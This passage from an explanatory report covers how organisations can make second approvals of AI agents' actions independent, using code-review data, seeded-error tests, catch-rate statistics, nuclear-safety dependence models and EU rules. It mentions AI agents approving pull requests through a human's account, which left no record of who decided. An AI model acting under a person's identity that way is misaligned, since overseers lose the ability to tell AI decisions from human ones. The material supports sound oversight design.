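| Human comments that instruct an AI tool | 28.4% | 25.9% | 1.6% |

In the shared repositories, people took part in reviewing about 30% of pull requests, whether an agent or a person had written them. But they did different things in each case. About a quarter of their comments on agents' work told an AI tool to do something, such as fix a failed test. The other comments don't all show careful reading either, because Duma and colleagues put "lgtm" ("looks good to me") and "thanks" in the same category as detailed criticism.

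AIDev's pull requests date from 2025, and review habits may have changed since. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed a different set of projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests those projects merged had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen close to the rate for human-written ones, about 14%.

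Other evidence suggests that individual reviewers become more lenient toward agent-written code over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later halves of the reviews done by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the period, so the change was not part of a general rise in leniency.

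The median wait for a review meanwhile rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think it more likely that requests waited longer in a queue and got less attention once somebody opened them, so the longer wait may not mean that reviewers had become more thorough. But they did not measure the code's quality, and if the agents improved during those months, more approvals and fewer comments would be the right response.

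A follow-up with the same reviewers gives another reason for caution. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, measured whether the comments became less varied, less technical or less likely to ask for something specific. Although the reviewers wrote less, their comments showed no significant decline on any of the four measures.

These results are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues, because a project can start requiring a human review for every agent-written change while its regular reviewers become quicker to approve.

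Volume could explain some of the leniency. In *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), Adam Manji, technical lead of a London startup, describes how his team of three used many coding agents in parallel. In the last 2.7 weeks of the study, they merged 332 pull requests, not counting routine updates by bots. That is about 40 per person per week, ten times as many as the median Google programmer reviewed a decade earlier. At 40 minutes each, reviewing them would have taken each person almost 27 hours a week.

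It is still unclear whether approving without reading lets more bugs through. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports practitioners' concern that agents can produce changes with far less effort than people need to review them, but it also cites research in which AI-written code went through more rounds of review than human code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Rahman and Shihab, who found that programmers modified agents' code less often than human code once it was in use, but that a larger share of those modifications were corrections. None of these findings gives a conditional catch rate.

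### Why the person who asked is the maker

Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the person who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' changes get independent review more often than people's do if that person counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if she counts as the author.

GitHub treats the person who asks for a change as the author, at least when its own coding agent, Copilot, makes the change. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when a repository requires approvals, that person's approval doesn't count towards the required number, so somebody else has to approve the change.

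There is good reason not to count the requester's approval. She chose and described the task, so if she misunderstood the problem, the agent will probably build her misunderstanding into the code, and she will probably approve it because it does what she asked. Counting her approval would also let one person and an agent satisfy a two-person rule, as they can on a Stripe account with a single team member. Before agents, she would have had to write the code herself and find a colleague to review it.

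The rule requires another person to approve the change, but it doesn't require the requester to have read it. When people wrote their own code, they had at least seen every line. Now, if the requester and the reviewer each rely on the other, neither may have read the change carefully, even though both names are on it. A team that wants two human checks needs the requester to record her own approval too, although GitHub won't count it.

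GitHub's rule also works only if the person who owns an account makes the decisions submitted through it. At Manji's company, all 263 changes merged into the main code in the final two weeks had an approval from an account other than the author's, so an auditor would have seen that every change complied with the rule. For 71 of them (27%), the only such approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agents, and neither he nor GitHub kept a record of which were which.

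### Can an AI reviewer supply the approval?

In September 2026, GitHub began letting administrators count Copilot's approval towards the number required, according to its announcement *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. The option is off by default. A repository's administrators can restrict it to certain files, for example by letting Copilot approve changes to the documentation but not to the payment code. New edits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's.

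This has an advantage over the practice at Manji's company, because the record shows that an AI system gave the approval. But in a repository that requires only one approval, a human author's change could now go ahead without a second person looking at it. If the option also covers changes that Copilot wrote, the same product could both write and approve a change, and GitHub's rule against counting the requester's approval would no longer guarantee that another human was involved.

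The main objection is that an AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes that an AI author makes. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, argues that models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes, and that a reviewer who sees only the code can't tell whether it does what the business needs. He tested this with small programs that each contained one planted bug. Anthropic's Claude caught all five textbook bugs in every run. Zietsman then chose five bugs that broke specialist rules in fields such as aviation and medical coding, and gave them to four AI reviewers, five times each.

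Claude missed two of the five programs every time. OpenAI's Codex caught the other three every time, a 60% catch rate, but it missed the same two, so as a second approver after Claude it would have stopped neither. Google's Gemini caught one of the two, a program that had swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude had described the swapped figures as the correct rule in all five runs. None of the four models caught the other program, which broke a rule about how hospitals list diagnoses. A model from another company can therefore help, but it may lack the same knowledge.

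Zietsman calls these experiments directional, and they are very small. He planted the bugs, so the experiments show that AI reviewers can miss the same bugs, but not that an AI author would have introduced them. They also included no human reviewers, though a programmer who has never worked in aviation would probably miss the swapped fuel reserves too. Automated tests based on the specialist rules caught every bug, but their author knew where the bugs were.

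Supporters of AI review reply that the realistic alternative is a busy person who barely looks at the change. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes replacing human approval with agents that check every change, run tests and scan for security problems. It argues that an agent can explain a change more fully than a senior engineer can in a rushed comment. The best evidence for this side is Anthropic's study of permission prompts, in which the AI check blocked most of the dangerous commands that human testers had approved.

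Those commands were obviously dangerous, however, so a reviewer needed attention more than outside knowledge. Outside knowledge mattered more for Zietsman's hardest bugs. Both engineers who worked with Manji said their reviews made a difference when they tested a change against something outside the diff. An AI reviewer could do some of this if it had access to the right records. For the command that would delete 4,000 customers, it could count the rows as easily as a person could.

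Adding a second AI review after the first has little measured benefit so far. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran AI reviewers on eight pieces of code with planted defects, three times each. The second pass never lost a defect the first had found, but it added only two or three detections in 24 attempts, all in the same piece of code. With identical instructions, the first pass made 15 detections in one set of runs and 20 in another, so chance variation was larger than any gain from the second pass. With only eight cases, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

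An AI review is therefore easier to justify as an addition to two human approvals than as a replacement for one of them. It can catch obvious mistakes that tired people miss, but a team that uses it to replace the second person loses whatever that person knows about the business. That loss is small if the person has been approving without reading, though the team can't tell this from fast approvals or a lack of comments.

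## How can an organisation test whether its second approval is independent?

Approval rates are no more informative than fast approvals. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the engineer sends a colleague 9,310 good actions and 60 bad ones. A careful colleague who stops 42 of the bad ones (70%) and wrongly refuses 5% of the good ones will approve 94.6% of the requests. A colleague who refuses 5.4% of requests at random, without reading them, will have the same approval rate but stop only about 3 of the bad actions.

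If the company investigates every refusal, it will identify the random refuser, because hardly any of his refusals are justified. It still won't know how many bad actions the careful colleague missed.

Signatures and agreement don't show that a second approval is independent either. At the Australian children's hospital, nurses completed nearly all the required double checks but hardly ever worked independently. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) examines AI agents that screen items for a human expert. It proves that if all the agents judge an item from the same representation, nobody can tell from their verdicts whether a consensus is correct, however many agents there are. The same reasoning applies to two people who judge a command only from the same summary.

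### What airports do

To measure a catch rate, the company needs actions it already knows are bad. It can plant harmless test items of this kind, called seeded errors, among the real requests.

Airports have an established test of this kind, called threat image projection. The X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of randomly selected bags, records whether the security officer notices it, and gives the officer feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied a European airport where officers caught 88% of these images on average. At many airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again. The system scores one person at a time, so an organisation adapting it to test two approvers has to record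 both verdicts on each item.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar test for people who oversee AI agents, using synthetic failures, known-bad outputs or replays of near misses. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws to measure the whole chain of AI monitors and human reviewers at AI companies. It reports that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. Anthropic's study of planted commands used hired testers and did not pair them.

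### Running the test

The organisation should start by collecting actions that would do real damage, such as past incidents, near misses, and ordinary requests with one detail changed. It should keep only those where a fact settles whether to approve them, such as a command that deletes 4,300 accounts when the engineer asked to delete 300 test accounts. If experts disagree about an action, an approver who says yes to it hasn't clearly missed anything. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions, weighted towards adversarial cases, and agreed only moderately on which were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

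The evidence must also exist outside the approval screen. If the colleague counts the rows in the database, the count must be 4,300, or the test will mislead the most careful approvers. Anthropic changed only the text of the prompt, which wouldn't be enough here. It is better to propose a command that would be harmful if it ran, and to make sure it cannot run.

The company needs at least two ways to stop the test request from running. The request can come from an account with no permission to change anything, and the approval software can discard it once both reviewers have given their verdicts. Somebody should try each block separately with a harmless command before the test begins.

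Both approvers then see the item in the usual queue, on the usual screen and with the usual amount of other work. If the colleague normally learns that the engineer has approved a request, he should learn it during the test too. But he normally never sees the items she refuses. The company can leave those out and still calculate his conditional catch rate. To compare that with his ordinary catch rate, though, it needs his verdict on every item, which means telling him that she approved some items she actually refused. Neither person should get feedback until both have answered, because a message in the team's chat about an odd request would spoil the item.

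Suppose the company seeds 200 errors and gets these results:

| | Colleague refused | Colleague approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer refused | 119 | 21 | 140 |
| Engineer approved | 21 | 39 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The colleague's ordinary catch rate is 140 out of 200, or 70%. His conditional catch rate uses only the row of items the engineer approved, and is 21 out of 60, or 35%. He caught 85% of the errors the engineer caught.

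The company should also count how many acceptable requests each approver refused during the test, because an approver who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* likewise sets out four possible outcomes of a screening decision, because a bag can be dangerous or harmless and the officer can flag it or not.

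The organisation should also record what the approvers looked at, because an approver who never counted the rows needs different help from one who saw 4,300 and approved anyway. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with a coding agent whose program contained a deliberately planted defect. In one task, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and rerunning the example provided might not have exposed this. Participants did some extra checking in 65 of 71 cases, but only 40 of those checks were relevant to the task. Of those 40, 35 produced evidence of the defect and 26 led the participant to resolve it.

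### How many seeded errors are enough?

Only the 60 errors that the engineer missed can be used to estimate the conditional catch rate. The colleague caught 21 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 48%. This rules out the 70% expected under independence, but the colleague could be catching anywhere from a quarter to nearly half of the engineer's misses.

Smaller losses take more seeded errors to detect. If the colleague's true conditional catch rate is 55%, the company needs about 77 of the engineer's misses, which takes about 257 seeded errors, to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 70%. If the true rate is 65%, the company needs about 2,250 seeded errors for the same chance. The test also needs more seeded errors when the first approver is better. If the engineer missed only 10% of errors, it would take 600 seeded errors to produce 60 misses.

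A pair that reviews 20 requests a day, one of which contains a seeded error, would need 200 working days to review 200 seeded errors. Ten pairs could do it in 20 days, but pooling their results can make independent approvals look dependent. Suppose that each person misses 10% of errors in five pairs and 50% in the other five, and that misses are independent within every pair. The pooled miss rate is 30%, yet second approvers catch only 57% of the errors that first approvers miss, rather than 70%, because most of those errors come from the weaker pairs. The company should compare each second approver's catch rate on errors the first approver missed with that same person's ordinary catch rate. It should also treat the confidence interval as too narrow, since several misses by one person are not entirely separate evidence.

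### Hard items or copying?

Some of the shared misses may come from items that are hard for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The company can allow for this by comparing items of similar difficulty.

Riz à Porta and colleagues measured difficulty by how often officers missed each threat image over a year. Each image was shown at least 29 times. Asking people how hard an image looks is less reliable. For threats in bags, the officers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.48 with the miss rates. A company could measure the difficulty of each seeded error by showing it to several staff outside the pair, each working alone, and recording the share who miss it.

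Suppose that 100 of the 200 seeded errors are easy and 100 are hard, and that the engineer and her colleague each miss 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones:

| Difficulty | Engineer missed | Colleague would catch if independent at this difficulty | Colleague caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Hard | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| Total | 60 | 34 | 21 |

If difficulty had no effect, the colleague would have caught 42 of the 60. Difficulty lowers the expected number to 34, but he caught only 21, which is 13 fewer than difficulty explains. The evidence is strongest among the hard items, where he would catch 15 or fewer out of 50 by chance less than 1% of the time.

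Copying could explain those 13, but so could a shared source of error. If the staff who tried the items alone used the same AI summary as the pair, any item with a misleading summary will already have counted as hard, so the remaining shared misses are more likely to come from something that passed between the two approvers. If the staff used separate evidence, the remaining misses will include the effect of the summary. Two levels of difficulty also don't capture that some hard items are harder than others, which alone would produce a few more shared misses.

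### When staff recognise the tests

Test items can look wrong for reasons unrelated to the danger. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport officers to rate 600 projected images. The officers judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through a shoe, that 26% showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, and that 34% had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% for images with the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% for those with the threat in a bag.

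Unrealistic images should generally be easier to detect, so the airport's 88% probably overstates how often officers would catch a real threat. The scores are still useful for comparing officers, because those who do well on projected images also tend to do well in a certification test.

Test items that people recognise can bias a test of two approvers in either direction. If an item is so artificial that both people refuse it, it raises the colleague's ordinary catch rate but not his conditional catch rate, which covers only the items the engineer missed. The gap between the two rates then looks larger than it should, and the colleague looks less independent than he is. If only the colleague recognises the item as a test, his conditional catch rate goes up and he looks more independent than he is. The company can ask people afterwards which requests they took for tests, and see whether the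 result changes without those items.

Even realistic test items can include only mistakes their writers have thought of, and the worst real action may be one that nobody at the company would think to write. Replaying near misses helps, but it covers only mistakes that somebody noticed. Frequent tests also make bad actions more common than usual, which helps people find them. This is a good reason for airports to use projected threats all year, but if a company tests for a month and stops, its approvers will probably do worse afterwards than the results suggest.

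A company that tests approvers without warning must tell them the rules beforehand. It should announce the programme but not the dates, and say who will see the results and how managers may use them. In some countries it may have to consult staff representatives. Airports need individual officers' scores to decide who needs retraining. A company that only wants to know whether its second approvals are independent can report results without names, so that approvers have less reason to concentrate on spotting tests. The rules should also cover any false statement that a colleague approved an item, ban tests during an emergency, and require the company to explain the test to both approvers afterwards. Approvers must report a suspicious request even if they think it's a test, because otherwise a real attack could go unreported.

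### Randomising what the second approver sees

Seeded errors can show that two approvers miss the same errors, but not why. To find out whether knowing the first verdict is a cause, the company can run a randomised comparison on its live requests.

The engineer decides each request first, and the software sends all of them to her colleague, including those she refused, so that he can't infer her verdict from receiving a request. For each request, a random draw determines whether he sees her verdict. An action still goes ahead only if both approve it. The company then compares how many of her mistakes he stops with and without seeing her verdict.

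This works even though nobody knows how many bad actions she approved. Random assignment should put about the same number of them in each group, so if the colleague stops twice as many in the blind group, his conditional catch rate there is about twice as high. Someone who doesn't know which group a request was in should judge whether each refusal was justified.

Bad actions are rare, so the comparison needs many requests. Suppose 2% of requests are bad, the engineer misses 30% of those, and her colleague stops 70% of her misses when blind and 35% when primed. With 10,000 requests, each group will contain about 30 of her misses. He will stop about 21 in the blind group and 10 or 11 in the primed group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The company would need about 22,000 requests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With seeded errors, it would need only about 210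 of them, or about 1,100 if blinding raised the rate from 55% to 70%.

The company should decide what to count before it starts, as Cymek did when she preregistered her study. It should count the bad actions stopped, the false alarms and the time taken, rather than rely on how confident people feel. In one of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

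Switching between blind and primed requests may also make the difference between them look smaller, because an approver who gets used to following verdicts may check less carefully even when he can't see one. The company could switch weekly or monthly instead, as the Dutch breast-screening programme did, but it would then need more data.

### Estimating what both approvers missed

If two people review the same requests without seeing each other's findings, the overlap between the problems they find gives a rough estimate of how many they both missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way. They catch and mark some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

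Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of bad actions that the two reviewers find, and m the number that both find. If their finds are independent, the second reviewer should find the same share of the first reviewer's finds as of all bad actions:

estimated total = n₁·n₂ / m

If one reviewer finds 40 problems, the other finds 30, and 20 of these are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together they found 50, so they probably both missed about 10. Multiplying the 20 that only the first found by the 10 that only the second found, then dividing by the 20 that both found, also gives 10.

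Correlated misses make this estimate too low. People who miss the same errors also tend to find the same errors, so m is larger than it would be under independence. In the seeded test above, each approver caught 140 of the 200 errors, including 119 that both caught. The formula estimates a total of about 165 errors, with about 4 missed by both approvers, but both actually missed 39. If their misses had been independent, both would have caught 98, and the formula would have given the correct total of 200.

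The estimate can still serve as a lower bound. Chang and Zhang give a hypothetical example in which three AI reviewers choose 200 of 1,000 papers for human experts, who accept 120 of them. Of the accepted papers, each AI reviewer alone chose 30, each pair chose 6 that the third did not, and all three chose the other 12. To estimate how many acceptable papers all three missed, Chang and Zhang look only at papers that the third reviewer did not choose. The first reviewer alone found 30 acceptable papers, the second alone found 30, and both found 6, so the estimate is 30 × 30 / 6 = 150. If the reviewers' finds are positively correlated, the true number is at least 150, so the reviewers found at most 120 out of 270, or 44%.

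This bound fails if the two reviewers tend to find different things. If one only reads commands and the other only runs tests, their findings may overlap so little that the formula overestimates the total.

Chang and Zhang propose checking a random sample of the papers the reviewers did not choose. In their example, checking 192 of the 800 remaining papers is enough to estimate the share of the whole collection that was missed to within five percentage points. Bad AI actions are usually much rarer. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, two approvers would let through 39 bad actions among roughly 8,900, so a sample of 192 would contain about one on average. The auditor also needs better evidence than the approvers had to avoid repeating their mistakes.

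### If there are no data

A company that hasn't tested its approvers can borrow a scale from nuclear safety. The method, called THERP, comes from Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Swain and Guttmann published in 1983. It estimates how likely a second task is to fail once the first has failed. Below, k is the second approver's ordinary miss rate, and the last two columns assume that both approvers miss 30%:

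| Dependence | Miss rate after the first approver has missed | Conditional catch rate | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 70% | 9% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 66.5% | 10% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 60% | 12% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 35% | 19.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 0% | 30% |

These levels are based on expert judgment. A 1980 draft of the handbook from NRC, the US nuclear regulator, places low, moderate and high dependence about 5%, 15% and 50% of the way from the ordinary miss rate to certain failure. The draft rejects an earlier version with steps of 25%, 50% and 75% because the jump from zero to low was too large. It calls the chosen values interim and recommends using real data wherever they exist. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that analysts still use the interim values unchanged.

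According to the draft, dependence rises when two tasks are close in time, place or function, and when the people have similar training, status and responsibilities. If in doubt about the level, the analyst should choose the higher one. For two operators who are equally responsible for watching the same control panels, the draft suggests moderate dependence, or high dependence if one of them is fairly passive. If somebody adds up a column of figures twice from the top, dependence between the two attempts is high. Adding from the bottom the second time makes it low but not zero, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times.

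*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), which covers a related method, argues that the cause of the first error also matters. If an operator understood the situation but pressed the wrong button, a later error is no more likely. If the operator misunderstood the situation, later errors are more likely until new information corrects the misunderstanding. A different crew or a long delay may not be enough to correct it. For the database command, a colleague who reads the same screen and knows the engineer's verdict should probably be rated at high dependence or above, while one who counts the rows himself might justify a lower rating.

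The choice between neighbouring levels of dependence can matter a great deal when approvers rarely make mistakes. If each approver misses 30% of bad actions, moving from zero to low dependence raises the second approver's miss rate only to 33.5%. If each misses 1%, the same move raises it to about 6%, so the pair lets through about six times as many bad actions.

Once the company has run a seeded test, it can replace the chosen level with a measurement. Yang and Park turn the THERP formulas round to calculate the percentage of dependence, a, from test counts:

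a = 100 · (m − w·k) / ( w · (1 − k) )

In this formula, w is the number of items the first approver missed and m is the number both missed. If the second approver also missed 39 of the first approver's 60 misses, and the ordinary miss rate is 30%, then a is 50%, which is the high level. Yang and Park applied the formula to student operators in a nuclear-plant simulator and got values from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each value rested on only one or two shared failures, and they took k from another handbook, so their results don't show whether Swain and Guttmann chose good levels.

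## Which AI actions deserve a second approval, and how should it be arranged?

Once a company knows how many of the engineer's mistakes her colleague stops, it can work out whether stopping them is worth his time. The answer depends heavily on which requests he reviews.

### What a second approval is worth

If the company measures everything in hours of work, the monthly value of a second approval is:

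net value = N·b·m₁·c·L − N·(t + w) − F·f

N is the number of actions, b the share that are bad, m₁ the first approver's miss rate, c the second approver's conditional catch rate, and L the average loss from a bad action. The second approver spends t hours on each request, and w hours are lost to the delay. The second approver also refuses F acceptable actions that the first would have let through, and each takes f hours to sort out.

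Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a month, ten of which are bad, and the engineer misses three of the bad ones. Her colleague also reviews all 1,000, spending ten minutes on each, and catches 35% of the bad actions she missed. He stops about one bad action a month, and the reviews take him 167 hours, roughly a full-time job.

Now suppose the company can pick out the riskiest 100 actions, and that these include eight of the ten bad ones:

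| | All 1,000 | Riskiest 100 | Other 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Bad actions the engineer misses | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Bad actions her colleague then stops | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| His reviewing time | 167 hours | 17 hours | 150 hours |
| Hours of review per bad action stopped | 159 | 20 | 714 |

Reviewing only the riskiest 100 keeps 80% of the benefit for a tenth of the time.

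False alarms further favour reviewing only the riskiest 100 actions. If each person independently refuses 5% of acceptable actions, the colleague adds about 47 wrong refusals a month when he reviews everything, and about four when he reviews the riskiest 100. If each wrong refusal takes up half an hour, that is about 24 hours a month compared with two. If the average bad action loses the company 40 hours of work, reviewing everything loses about 148 hours a month overall, while reviewing the riskiest 100 saves about 15. These totals leave out the harm from delay, which may be close to zero for an overnight clean-up but large for a repair to a broken website.

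The calculation assumes that each person does as well on risky requests as on routine ones. If the risky requests are also subtler, the engineer will miss more of them and her colleague will stop a smaller share of those she misses.

### Choosing the riskiest actions

The company should rank actions by the chance that they are bad multiplied by the harm they would do. A draft report with a 5% chance of an error that takes an hour to fix has an expected loss of three minutes. A permanent deletion with a 0.5% chance of losing 1,000 hours has an expected loss of five hours. With the miss and catch rates above, a second approval saves an average of about 19 seconds on the report and 32 minutes on the deletion, so only the deletion justifies a ten-minute review.

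Nuclear sites must also choose which valves and switches a second person should check. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) lets a site exempt a component if setting it wrongly would not stop the system from working, or if an operator would learn of the mistake immediately. A supervisor should approve each exemption. A light that shows a valve's position is not enough to justify an exemption, because the light can be wrong. An AI agent's message that its action succeeded deserves at least as much suspicion.

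The company will sometimes classify a dangerous action as routine. Spot checks would reveal these mistakes slowly, because a random 45 of the other 900 actions would include a dangerous one only about once in ten months. The company will probably learn more by checking, after every incident and near miss, how its software had classified the action.

### Five ways to arrange it

The arrangements below differ in cost and in the kind of independence they provide. None of them makes the second approver free to refuse, because that freedom depends on rank, workload and how managers treat refusals.

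| Arrangement | Independence it supplies | What it leaves out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two signatures on one screen | A different person | Different evidence; a hidden first verdict | Reading time |
| Blind second check | A different person who doesn't know the first verdict | Different evidence | Reviewing requests that the first person refuses |
| Second person with different evidence | A different person and separate information | A hidden first verdict, unless the software also hides it | Time and tools to get the evidence |
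| Specialist who checks one aspect | A different person with different knowledge | Every other aspect of the action | Time of somebody scarce |
| Delayed review of a reversible action | Evidence of what the action did | Any chance to prevent the action | Repairs, and harm in the meantime |

Reviewing time per bad action stopped is a better measure of a second approval than time per review. Suppose the second approver can read the same screen as the first in ten minutes, with a conditional catch rate of 35%, or spend 15 minutes reading the screen and querying the database, with a rate of 70%. For the riskiest 100 actions, reviews with the database query take 25 hours and stop 1.68 bad actions, or about 15 hours for each one. Reading only the screen takes about 20 hours for each. Reviews with the query would take less time per bad action stopped as long as each took under 20 minutes, twice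 the time needed to read the screen alone.

A specialist can stop more bad actions in less time. Suppose half of the engineer's mistakes concern which records a command affects, and a database administrator catches 90% of those with a three-minute review. The administrator stops 1.08 bad actions a month in five hours, more than the colleague stops in 17 hours. But she stops none of the other half, so the company has to know what kinds of mistakes its first approvers make.

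Delayed review suits actions that the company can undo. The agent could deactivate the accounts with no login date and wait two weeks before permanently deleting them. Some of the 4,000 customers would complain that they couldn't log in, and their complaints would be evidence that no approver had at the start. But those customers would lose their service for a time.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that when reviewers check only a sample of decisions after they take effect, any harm may already have happened, and people whose cases fall outside the sample may live with errors that nobody notices. It recommends larger samples where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

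### What copying does to a group of reviewers

A simulation in *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) shows the difference between a blind check and separate evidence. One AI agent proposes an answer to a yes-or-no question, three others review it, and the majority decides. Each agent on its own is wrong 10% of the time. On a tenth of the tasks, all four make the same judgment, right or wrong. On the rest, their errors are independent.

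When the reviewers never copy the proposal, the group is wrong 3.52% of the time. When each has an 80% chance of copying it, the group is wrong 9.64% of the time, so four agents do hardly better than one. If any reviewer can block an action, a wrong proposal passes only when all three approve it, and the chance of that rises from 10.1% to 59.6% with the same increase in copying. If the reviewers commit to their answers before they see the proposal, the group's error rate stays at 3.52% however inclined they are to copy.

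Wang also describes two proposer-reviewer pairs that nobody could tell apart from their votes, even knowing the right answers. Every proposer and reviewer is wrong 10% of the time. In the first pair, the two share a judgment on 80% of tasks and never copy. In the second, their own judgments are independent, but the reviewer copies the proposer 80% of the time. Both pairs agree on 96.4% of tasks, and in both the reviewer catches 18% of the proposer's errors. Hiding the proposal raises that rate to 90% in the second pair but leaves it at 18% in the first. A company whose second approver catches few errors should therefore try hiding the first verdict and, if that changes nothing, give the approver different evidence.

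In the simulation, blinding protected against copying and lost little when nobody copied. It lowered the net value of a task only from 0.874 to 0.871 in that case, on a scale where a task done correctly is worth 1 before deductions. With heavy copying, continually testing the reviewers and choosing the best arrangement cut errors to 1.77%, but the tests lowered net value by more than the improvement raised it. This happened in five of the six environments that Wang simulated, so a company has reason to test its approvals occasionally rather than constantly.

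These results come from a model whose error rates and prices Wang chose. Only AI agents copy in the model, and it assumes that people's errors are independent, which the evidence from programmers and radiologists contradicts. It also assumes that a copied answer adds no useful information. The simulation shows the effect of copying at a given rate, but does not estimate how often human approvers copy.

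### How existing rules define the second person

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires at least two people to verify each remote biometric identification separately. It exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum only where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

The rule covers only remote identification. The European Commission gives the example of a camera used at a stadium entrance to identify banned visitors, which falls outside the definition because people actively step in front of the camera to get in. Comparing a face from CCTV with an indexed collection of internet photographs counts as remote identification.

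The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July and set the current starting date of 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by that December date comes under the rule only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

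Under a recital in the AI Act, the two people may work for the same organisation, and the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. The rule does not require them to use different evidence, so both could compare the same two photographs, as the FBI's examiners compared the same two fingerprints before the arrest of Brandon Mayfield. The word "separately" also does not specify whether the second person may know the first one's conclusion.

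The U.S. Department of Energy order *Conduct of Operations* (2026), approved in August, requires American nuclear sites to specify when equipment needs independent verification and when, if ever, "concurrent dual verification" is enough. In independent verification, a separate qualified person checks that an operation or a component's position meets set criteria. In concurrent dual verification, the second person observes or confirms the work.

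The department's 1993 guide, written for an earlier order, recommends separating the operator and the verifier by time and distance, because a verifier who watches the operator read the procedure, find the label and turn the valve will naturally assume that the operator did it correctly. If the verifier instead arrives later and goes through the procedure alone, he is likely to notice a misread label.

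Some work doesn't allow a separate check afterwards. An operator may set a valve partly open by closing it and counting the turns as it reopens, so a verifier who repeated the count would undo the setting. With other equipment, a mistake could shut down something critical before anyone could check. Under the guide, both people on such jobs identify the component separately and agree on what to do, and the verifier then watches the work. A check would also come too late after an agent permanently deleted accounts, so the engineer and her colleague would each work out which accounts should go before either approves the command.

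The guide separates the people more strictly than the evidence they use. When a worker tags equipment to show that nobody may operate it, the verifier uses the same procedures, drawings and labels as the worker, so a wrong drawing would mislead both. According to the guide, two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, but this is too optimistic if some mistakes are easy for everyone to make. The guide does recommend using more than one technique where possible, such as trying a valve by hand and reading the pressure.

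The department has a stricter rule for the estimate staff make, before starting a reactor, of how far they will have to withdraw the control rods for the chain reaction to sustain itself. After at least two incidents in which nobody noticed an error in this estimate until the start-up was under way, the department required two independent calculations. If a computer program does the arithmetic, two people must determine its inputs separately. A manager must reconcile any difference before the reactor starts. Two approvers who consult the same AI assistant could apply the same rule by separately collecting the facts they give it, although a fault in the assistant would still affect both answers.

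The EDPS paper offers guidance and does not interpret the law. It describes a sequential form of the four-eyes principle, which suits cases where there is time to reflect, and a parallel form, in which neither person knows the other's decision. It cites Schikora's bribery experiment to support the four-eyes principle in general. This is odd because Schikora found that pairs of officials completed more corrupt deals than officials acting alone.

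| Rule or guidance | Different person | Different evidence | First verdict hidden | Freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(5) | Required | Not required | Unclear | Partly, since both people need authority |
| Independent verification | Required | Encouraged, but the same documents are allowed | Partly, since the verifier doesn't watch the work but knows the intended result | Partly, since the verifier must stop and report a discrepancy, which a supervisor resolves |
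| Concurrent verification | Required | Not required | No, since the two agree on the action first | Partly, since both must agree |
| EDPS, sequential form | Recommended | Not mentioned | No | Recommended |
| EDPS, parallel form | Recommended | Not mentioned | Recommended | Recommended |

None of these rules requires different evidence for an ordinary check, though the two reactor calculations come closest. A company that copied any of the rules for its AI agents would have to add that requirement itself.

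### Cheaper protection than a second person

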